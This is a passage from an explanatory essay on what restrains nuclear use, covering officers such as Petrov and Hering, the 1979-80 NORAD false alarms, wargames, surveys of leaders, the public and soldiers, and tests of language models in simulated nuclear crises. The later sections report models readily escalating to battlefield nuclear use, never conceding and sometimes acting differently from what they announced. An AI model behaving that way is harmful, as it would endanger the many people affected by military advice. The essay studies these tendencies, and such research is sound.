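Mindling was not on Okinawa either, and procedures may have changed by 1965. He accepts that something unusual may have happened on Bordne's shift, but thinks memory has exaggerated it. Another problem is that a timeline published with Ota's report lists only the first of the four launch sites as becoming operational in 1962. Without documents or a second named witness from the crews, the story is too weak to count as evidence of restraint.

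### How forces make refusal unlikely

Armed forces want operators to catch errors, but they put most of their effort into making sure that a real order will be carried out.

*Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes how US officers prepare to operate Minuteman missiles, the land-based part of the nuclear force. They spend two or three months learning the weapon and the procedures for war orders, and must be highly proficient in both to graduate. They practise in a simulated launch centre, then train for another month or two at their base before their first real shift. By then, they have rehearsed responding to a launch message many times. Anyone visibly reluctant would presumably not get that far.

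Commanders also divide the work so that no single refusal matters much, as with the two-vote rule for a missile squadron. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system could bypass reluctant or dead intermediaries by using command rockets to send launch orders straight to individual silos.

A launch message doesn't include reasons, and crews may not know their targets either. According to the later launch officer on Okinawa, only the planning staff knew the missiles' targets, and the crew only entered settings. Mindling adds that if anyone had tried to stop a genuine launch, the others would have treated the attempt as an enemy action and used guns if necessary.

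In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam and was training to become a missile officer, asked about this lack of explanation. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". He had assumed that checks and balances would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force removed him from missile duty.

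Hering wanted to know how he could meet his legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, but he had not refused anything. The Orders Project's *Sourcebook* explains that following orders is no defence for a crime, but service members can also be prosecuted for disobedience. A missile crew has no safe way to comply with both rules. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) concludes that Hering's question has no good answer.

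An Air University article, *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization*, objects to the idea that trained professionals would stand by during an illegal nuclear attack. It points out that the president consults others and cannot physically carry out a strike if his advisers oppose it. This is a reasonable argument about generals, who may hear the president's reasons. It does not extend to the crew in a launch centre, who could have complete integrity and still not know that anything was wrong.

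The Air Force had a reason to be strict, because if every crew judged the president's sanity for itself, an enemy might doubt that the United States would retaliate, and a crew might refuse a justified order. But when the Air Force removed Hering, it also taught other officers not to ask questions like his.

### Doubting a warning and refusing an order

When Petrov doubted a warning of an attack, he was not disobeying anyone. His superiors wanted to know whether the attack was real, and he was there to help them find out. "That was my job", he told the BBC. Refusing a valid order is much harder, because the operator has to decide that his superiors are wrong, not merely misinformed, and then defy them while trained colleagues are ready to carry out the order without him.

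No one had ordered Savitsky and Arkhipov to fire. They had to judge whether they were under attack, which makes B-59 closer to Petrov's case than to a mutiny. Even in Bordne's story, Bassett suspected that the order was a mistake and asked his superiors to check it. Nothing in the story suggests that he would have disobeyed if they had confirmed it properly.

None of these men refused a nuclear order that he believed was genuine. No operator is known to have received one since 1945, so there is no historical evidence of how many would refuse, and surveys and experiments on obedience offer only indirect evidence. It is therefore also hard to say how much restraint would be lost if AI systems took over the operators' work. Software in Petrov's role would take over a judgment that he is known to have made well, but nobody has observed the kind of refusal that might be lost if software replaced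 a missile crew.

Armed forces could encourage doubt about warnings without weakening obedience, but the Soviet military did little to reward such doubt. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors praised him and promised him a reward, then reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. He believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and the scientists who built the system.

### The operators nobody remembers

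Petrov and Arkhipov are famous because they held back. An operator who passes on a false alarm that someone else then catches is unlikely to become famous, and one who starts a nuclear war might leave no survivors to report it. The known cases therefore cannot show how often operators hold back. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of the others would have reported an attack.

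Secrecy also distorts the record. Petrov kept quiet for ten years, and the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost forty. Other operators may have prevented a disaster and never spoken about it, and some may have followed the machine or the message and been lucky.

In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, all but one recognised it as an error and ignored it. The remaining centre put its unit on alert. This is encouraging about people's ability to spot a mistake, but the order was only for an alert, and the centres that ignored it did so because they thought it was false.

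## The case that procedures, delay and luck did the work

Even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm in 1983, Soviet launch procedures would probably have prevented a war. Some scholars think the same is true of many other cases, and that it is a mistake to look for the person who held back. They look instead at what the system made easy or hard, and at how often it failed without causing harm.

### Always and never

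The political scientist Peter Feaver described what he called the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of civilian control over US nuclear weapons. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate order comes, even if a surprise attack has already killed much of the chain of command. They also want the weapons never to work without such an order, whether because of an accident, a theft or an officer acting alone.

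Many measures that help with one of these aims hurt the other. A lock that stops a rogue crew also stops a loyal crew that has lost contact with whoever holds the code. Truman favoured "never" when he kept the bombs with a civilian agency, while Eisenhower favoured "always" when he gave commanders advance authority to use them.

### Can an organization avoid accidents?

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares two theories about whether organizations can meet the "never" requirement. High-reliability theorists had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They thought an organization could do dangerous work almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, backups took over when parts failed, and staff trained constantly and learned from mistakes.

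The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in some systems, meaning inevitable in the long run, though not necessarily frequent. Such accidents happen when the parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and one step leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding a backup to such a system can make things worse, because it is one more part that can interact with the rest.

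The absence of an accidental nuclear war seems to favour the optimists, but Sagan found many near misses in US records and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Both sides can find support in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### A test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, computer screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon, at its backup command post in Maryland, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles.

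NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The senior duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The next level up, a missile attack conference, would have included the president. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described what followed in a memo to Jimmy Carter, which is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, and within a minute officers at both places saw that it did not match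 the display. The warning satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's screen.

Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first false data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

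By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered an increased alert for them, and the State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979) gave NATO allies the same assurance. But Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of an attack, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Forden's account is compatible with Brown's, because the launch centres could have received a warning without anyone ordering an increased alert, but Kimball's is not. Brown had better information than later writers, though he also had a reason to reassure the president.

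Brown's memo did not reassure Carter, who wrote on it that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, complained of "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" that made it impossible to work out what had happened. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already objected in a message reproduced by the National Security Archive that the world could be on the brink without the president knowing. He wanted such errors excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent".

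### The 46-cent chip

The next serious failure came seven months later, at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes it in detail. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Shortly after the first warning, SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because the bombers might not escape a real attack if the crews waited for certainty.

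The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon SAC's screen showed land-based missiles as well, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference triggered a routine in which the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

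The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display that showed what it was sending.

On 6 June, engineers looking for the fault ran the system in the same configuration. The fault recurred, and SAC crews started their engines again. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

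The best-known story about the November alarm may describe an alarm in June instead. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken by a call at three in the morning and told that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he heard that it was a false alarm. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to November, but Kimball dates it to 3 June. June fits the time of the call better, because Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The number 2,200 also looks like the output of a chip that turned zeros into twos, although 250 does not.

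### What the procedures contributed

Independent confirmation contributed most. In both alarms, false data entered the system downstream of the sensors, and officers could tell it was false by checking direct lines from the sensors. This did not require unusual courage or insight. According to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 1,544 routine ones. Only two went as far as a threat assessment conference that year, and no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference. This is the best evidence for the procedural view, since a system that depended on heroes would be unlikely to get through so many alarms.

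Delay gives people time to recognize a false alarm, because no missile arrives. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. It had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, was on the conference call and described it that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The Pentagon's duty officer "technically" should have brought Brzezinski and Brown into the call, but he held off while no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact passed. Odom found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that were left.

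That autumn Odom argued against a new option in the US war plan, which was to launch missiles while an attack was on its way. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this, and that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, also thought the option weakened an older safeguard of waiting for confirmation of an attack. The case for delay is strongest when enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate afterwards. SAC's bombers might not have survived on the ground, so their crews started the engines before anyone had finished checking the warning.

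The separation of duties was another safeguard. NORAD judged whether an attack was happening, while SAC controlled many of the forces that would respond. SAC's commander could order crews to start their engines but could not send them to attack without decisions by other people. Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the two jobs separate because they involved different considerations and people would have to do both under extreme pressure. They admitted that there had been "little or no formal study" of the question.

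Physical barriers to firing mattered less in these alarms. Electronic locks guard against someone who acts without an order, but they don't stop a leader who believes a false warning from ordering a launch.

Procedures also determine what happens when nobody makes a decision. Under the standing order of 1945, the bombing continued unless Washington stopped it. In November 1979 nobody asked Carter about retaliation, and because a launch required his order, no missiles flew.

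### The argument from luck

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that control cannot explain every escape from nuclear disaster. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he warns that people become overconfident when they treat a lucky outcome as proof that a crisis was manageable. His argument allows that safeguards may be useful, but holds that survival alone cannot show that they are good enough.

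Simple arithmetic supports him. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 1 percent in every year since 1945, independently of the other years, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the 81st power, or about 44 percent. With an annual risk of 0.1 percent, it would be about 92 percent. The absence of an attack is therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher one, even though one is ten times the other. It is much better evidence against an annual risk of 5 percent, which would leave less than a 2 percent chance of going so long without an attack.

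Luck may also have mattered in the false alarms. Sagan argued that they might have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. A coincidence with a test was quite possible. On the evening of 14 March 1980, US sensors detected Soviet missiles launched from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), SAC's readiness changed two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, and the president's airborne command post started rolling. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

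If the simulated attack of November had appeared on the screens that evening, the sensors would have confirmed part of it. The officers would probably still have noticed that a thousand or more missiles were missing, but it would have taken them longer. No safeguard kept the two events four months apart, and no one designed the chip to produce obvious nonsense when it failed.

Official reviewers disagreed about how dangerous the alarms were. Senators Hart and Goldwater, impressed by how many steps remained before a launch, denied that the June incidents had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They thought that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". Congress's auditors at the GAO were worried by how far the alarms had got. They wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and the GAO testified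 four years later that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

### Telling luck from good design

Crediting procedures still gives people a role, because people wrote the procedures and could have written different ones. Two precautions, for example, could have been taken earlier. Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing software but was turned down for "lack of funds". Afterwards the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, but after June 1980, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

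Someone also had to judge the evidence. The duty officer on 3 October 1979 avoided a bigger alarm by not following the procedure exactly. Hart and Goldwater doubted that checklists could cover every situation. They also asked whether the officers, who had handled false data well, could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. That question concerns the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma, and the fact that officers correctly dismissed false alarms does little to answer it.

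One way to tell design from luck is to ask whether a safeguard would still have worked if the incidental facts had been different. The direct lines from the sensors do well on this test, because engineers had installed them beforehand and they revealed both a realistic simulated attack and a random string of numbers as false alarms, at different times of day. It was luck that the Soviets tested no missiles on 9 November, since nobody had arranged that and a test could easily have taken place.

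NORAD does worse on a second test, which is whether the organization understands its failures well enough to predict the next one. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. The ban addressed the fault that had just occurred, but it could not prevent a different part from failing in June. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, had written soon after the November alarm that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

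Nobody could say exactly how common false alarms were. Carter learned from *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978) that there had been seven since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had judged each one false. But NORAD's spokesmen told the senators' investigators in 1980 that its computers and communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year. The two figures may refer to different kinds of error. NORAD could not have settled the matter, because it kept no records of these equipment errors until June 1980.

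## Wargames and surveys: who holds back when tested

No president since Truman has ordered a nuclear attack, so the historical record is a poor guide to how leaders respond when faced with that choice, or how many officers would carry out the order. Researchers have studied these questions by inventing crises and recording what people do in them. More recently, they have tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in similar crises.

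If political leaders are the main source of restraint, we would expect people who play leaders in wargames to turn down nuclear options even when the military case looks good. If operators are the main source, we would expect soldiers to be ready to refuse an order.

### Officials in Cold War games

From 1958 to 1972, senior American officials and officers took part in political-military wargames, working through an invented crisis and then discussing their decisions. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 of these games, some with nuclear-armed opponents and some without. The players generally chose not to launch nuclear attacks, and they gave their reasons in the discussions.

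Fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, doubts about the military usefulness of nuclear weapons in nine, and worry about reputation in eight. Players raised ethical objections in only three and precedent in one. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a scholarly review of the study, concludes that if there was a moral taboo against nuclear weapons, most policymakers hardly shared it.

The officials were still quite cautious. The designers of one game, DETEX, had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, yet the players on the American side could not see how nuclear bombing "could effectively deter further attack". But restraint based on calculation depends on the situation. Against an enemy who cannot retaliate, and with a target that only a nuclear weapon could destroy, the two most common reasons for restraint in these records would disappear.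 Truman faced an enemy without nuclear weapons in Korea and still held back. His horror at killing women and children may have been part of the reason, but few of the officials in the games expressed such horror.

Ludvik finds several weaknesses in the evidence. Pauly's appendix describes most scenarios in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is no surprise that none of the players used nuclear weapons. Ludvik also considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable. The players also knew that nobody would die. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played games designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". The resemblance he noticed is encouraging,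 but it doesn't show that people make the same choices in games and in real crises.

### The American public

Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. This difference is a reason to be careful with opinion surveys, which make up much of the other evidence.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran survey experiments on the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Support for a nuclear strike rose with its military advantage over a conventional one, which suggests that many respondents judged the bomb by its results. Ludvik counts the study among the growing evidence that moral inhibitions against nuclear use are weak.

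*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on Iran would save 20,000 American troops. Scientific American reports that approval fell only from about 56 percent if the strike killed 100,000 Iranians to about 48 percent if it killed two million. About 59 percent would support a president who ordered the strike, whichever death toll they had read. Some people who would not have chosen the strike would therefore have backed a president who did, so public opinion could not be relied on to restrain a president.

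The story made the choice unusually easy by promising to save a definite number of Americans, and respondents had no responsibility for the result. Their answers can also change when they learn more. A study summarised in World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* found that vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack made people less willing to support one. In the same study, respondents with military experience approved more of conventional strikes and less of nuclear strikes.

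*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) suggests that leaders may be subject to the same influences. Consumer psychology has found that small details of context can change what people buy, and the paper argues that similar distortions may affect decisions about nuclear weapons. If so, the way an aide words a strike option could influence even an experienced president.

### In the president's place

Officials in the Cold War games had colleagues to argue with. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a nuclear weapons researcher, built a virtual reality simulation in which each participant plays the president. After taking the oath of office, the participant learns that missiles appear to be heading for the United States. According to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a page by Kütt's institute in Hamburg (IFSH), participants have 15 minutes to choose a response, and the retaliatory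 options would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

The simulation is called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card with the president's codes. Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington took part between September and December 2021, according to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, the project's page from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Two-thirds chose to launch, even when warned that the alarm might be false, according to Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner. Weiner's explanation is that people in a crisis fall back on language and habits learned from institutions, and try to protect military assets before human lives.

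This result counts against relying on leaders to hold back, at least when they have only minutes to decide. Time pressure may not explain the whole difference between these participants and Pauly's officials, because the participants were also less senior and believed an attack was already under way.

The two-thirds figure needs some caution, because Riles does not say how many people took part or whether the students and the professionals behaved differently. Transcripts of the sessions and interviews are in a data archive (Weiner and Kütt 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*), but a paper by Weiner, Kütt, the psychologist Paul Slovic and others was still a manuscript when Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* listed it. The scenario also encourages haste, because its deadline is when the attack would destroy the land-based missiles. A real president could let that deadline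 pass and still have the submarines.

### Soldiers and an order to bomb a city

In June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 750 US veterans and active-duty personnel about nuclear orders. One question asked how they would respond to an order to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44 percent said they would comply, 42 percent said they would refuse, and 14 percent chose "other". The margin of error was 4.3 percentage points, so the survey cannot show whether compliance or refusal is more common.

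Even refusal on this scale might not stop a launch. Suppose each of the ten officers controlling a Minuteman squadron had a 42 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. Both members of a crew would turn their keys about 34 percent of the time (0.58 × 0.58). Since two of the five crews are enough, the missiles would still launch about 55 percent of the time.

Real missile crews would probably refuse less often than the survey respondents did. Respondents were told that the target was a civilian city, which crews would not learn from a launch message, and they were veterans and serving personnel in general, not officers trained for missile duty.

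Stated intentions are a weak guide to what service members would do after a real order to destroy a city. Nobody can check these answers against such a case, and older research on obedience gives reason to doubt them. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram described his experiments of the early 1960s to people, they predicted that they would defy the experimenter. In the best-known version, about two-thirds of participants gave what they believed was the strongest electric shock. General Spaatz's conduct in 1945 fits this pattern, since he disliked destroying cities but carried out his orders.

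The people who answered "other" may have described reluctance more realistically. Some said their decision would depend on whether an enemy had used a nuclear weapon first, or whether they trusted the president's motives. Many said they would ask for clarification, demand more information or protest to their superiors, and others said they would resign or desert. One expected to "become violently ill". A general who asked for more information could delay an order, as Kehler suggested, but a missile crew would have little chance to do so.

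Over the two weeks of the survey, 32 percent of respondents supported the president's sole authority, but support fell by ten percentage points as the bombing of Iran unfolded. People's answers in a quiet month may therefore be a poor guide to what they would think in a crisis.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Early tests of language models found that they tended to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons.

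*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in the same US-China crisis game. It found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". But the game had no nuclear options, and the models are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The games covered seven kinds of crisis.

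On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew this was an accident.

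Payne reports battlefield nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The models differed in how far they escalated. The table counts a game between two copies of a model twice, so each model has 14 appearances.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
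| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models could concede in eight ways, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but never did, even when losing. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of their choices. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but seldom in response to threats. After a nuclear-level action by one side, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

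GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it was cautious, used nuclear weapons in one of six appearances, and lost every game against another model. When the side with less territory at a set deadline would lose, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight appearances and won six. The deadline made the model less cautious by making defeat final. It did not reduce the model's time to think, as it would a president's.

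### How far the game encouraged escalation

Payne's scoring rules favoured force. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, so a side that made a concession normally lost territory. Threats of strategic attack had much less effect on territory unless either side had already used a battlefield nuclear weapon. Payne meant this rule to keep bluffs from winning too easily, but it also made first use more valuable. The game treated an all-out attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn.

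The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that their opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher, argued that the simulation seemed to give strong incentives to escalate, according to *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026).

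All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule made its choices more severe. On one of those two turns, GPT-5.2 had described its attack as "strictly limited to military targets". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne still writes of GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. The scale of actions ranks a threat against cities above the use of a battlefield weapon, so the 95 percent figure may include a few games in which a side threatened cities without having used a nuclear weapon.

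These flaws make the game a poor measure of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. But different models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the flaws do not explain everything. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne's best-supported finding is that a model that holds back in one setting may not do so in another.

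### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, uses single questions instead of long games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

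In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and 23 percent from GLM, another Chinese model.

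GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in Payne's study but recommended their use in under 2 percent of its answers here. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts games and the second counts individual answers. Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns, and a model that chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time, independently on each turn, would do so at least once in about 28 percent of games of that length. The remaining gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way one side's escalation provokes the other's.

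The answers were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model's recommendations included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, though only the order of the options had changed between attempts. For DeepSeek, another Chinese model, the figure was 42 percent.

Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). This may partly reflect real differences in policy, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three models, by at most eight percentage points. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a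 nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese.

The benchmark's main weakness is that no people answered the same questions, so it cannot show whether the models are more or less restrained than human advisers. Experts, too, might disagree with one another or change their minds on a second attempt. The multiple-choice format also leaves out much of what a good adviser would do, such as asking for more information or consulting allies. In a small sample of escalation questions where models could reject the options, they did so 19 percent of the time.

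### What simulated play can show

Games with human players are best at showing how people reason. Researchers can see which reports players distrust, how a group changes its members' minds, and how players explain their choices afterwards. Games are less useful for learning how often the same people would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Some players may be bolder than they would be in office because no real deaths are at stake, while others may be careful because colleagues are watching.

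Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that contests between language models should not be called wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgment and a game without people can only provide information about the models. They are not surprised that models escalate. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts for private meetings.

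This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because developers do not publish everything that goes into their models. Pauly's records offer some support. They cover the kind of private discussion that Panda and Reddie have in mind, and the officials in them were more reluctant than public American threats suggest.

Tests of models could be more realistic than tests of people in one respect. A language model advising a real commander would also receive and produce text, so researchers could closely reproduce its working conditions. Payne's and Jensen's tests did not try to do this. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which might change its answers, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Developers have also replaced many of the models in these studies with newer ones.

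Neither study tested what a person does with a model's advice. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia played by ChatGPT, but the model was their opponent, not their adviser.

### Could a machine be more restrained?

Some writers think a well-designed AI might hold back when a frightened leader would not. A machine would not panic, tire or worry about looking weak to its colleagues. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* describes how bias and emotion can distort a leader's judgment and make escalation more likely. Such writers fear decisions like those of the virtual reality participants who launched despite the chance of a false alarm.

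Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, suggest in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that in fast conventional war, an AI built to be sensitive to human risk "may produce more compassionate choices" than a person using an AI designed only to support decisions. A person who has to approve too many attacks too quickly may stop thinking about each one. They also cite an experiment in which people judged job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them, and suggest that AI recommendations might also have strange effects on military decisions.

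Payne's view of fear is almost the opposite. He thinks intense fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev step back in 1962, and that models may lack the restraint that comes from imagining Hiroshima. Both views could be right, because fear works differently in different situations. Kennedy had days in which fear could make him look for a way to avoid war, but a president who believes missiles will land in ten minutes may launch out of fear.

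The tests of models are inconclusive. Claude never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but an earlier version used battlefield nuclear weapons in most of its games. A fairer comparison with people would give models the same simulated missile attack that Weiner and Kütt used, with the same warnings that it might be a false alarm.

Even if developers could build a reliably restrained AI, a government might not want it. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents came to predict GPT-5.2's restraint and exploited it. A state that feared being exploited in the same way would have a reason to train the restraint out of its system, or to keep it only for situations where holding back would put the state at little disadvantage.

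A more modest proposal would use AI to help leaders hold back while leaving the decision to them. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggested that detecting an attack faster could give a president more time to decide, including whether to wait. Chris McGuire, another former official, welcomed AI in warning systems but insisted that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. The extra minutes would help only if the president used them to check the warning and military planners did not fill them by adding options to the briefing.

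Governments can get some of the restraint that people hope for from AI without using it. To avoid launching on a false alarm, a government can decide in advance not to launch until a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory, as Soviet planners had done before Petrov's false alarm.

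## Whether a human decision means much when AI supplies the information

People can hold back from a strike only if they have a reason to, and most people in the chain of command depend on others for their information. The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 dismissed false attacks because they could compare their screens with the sensors. If software had already merged the two into a single assessment, they would have had nothing to compare. They would still have been in the loop, but they might not have been able to act as a restraint.

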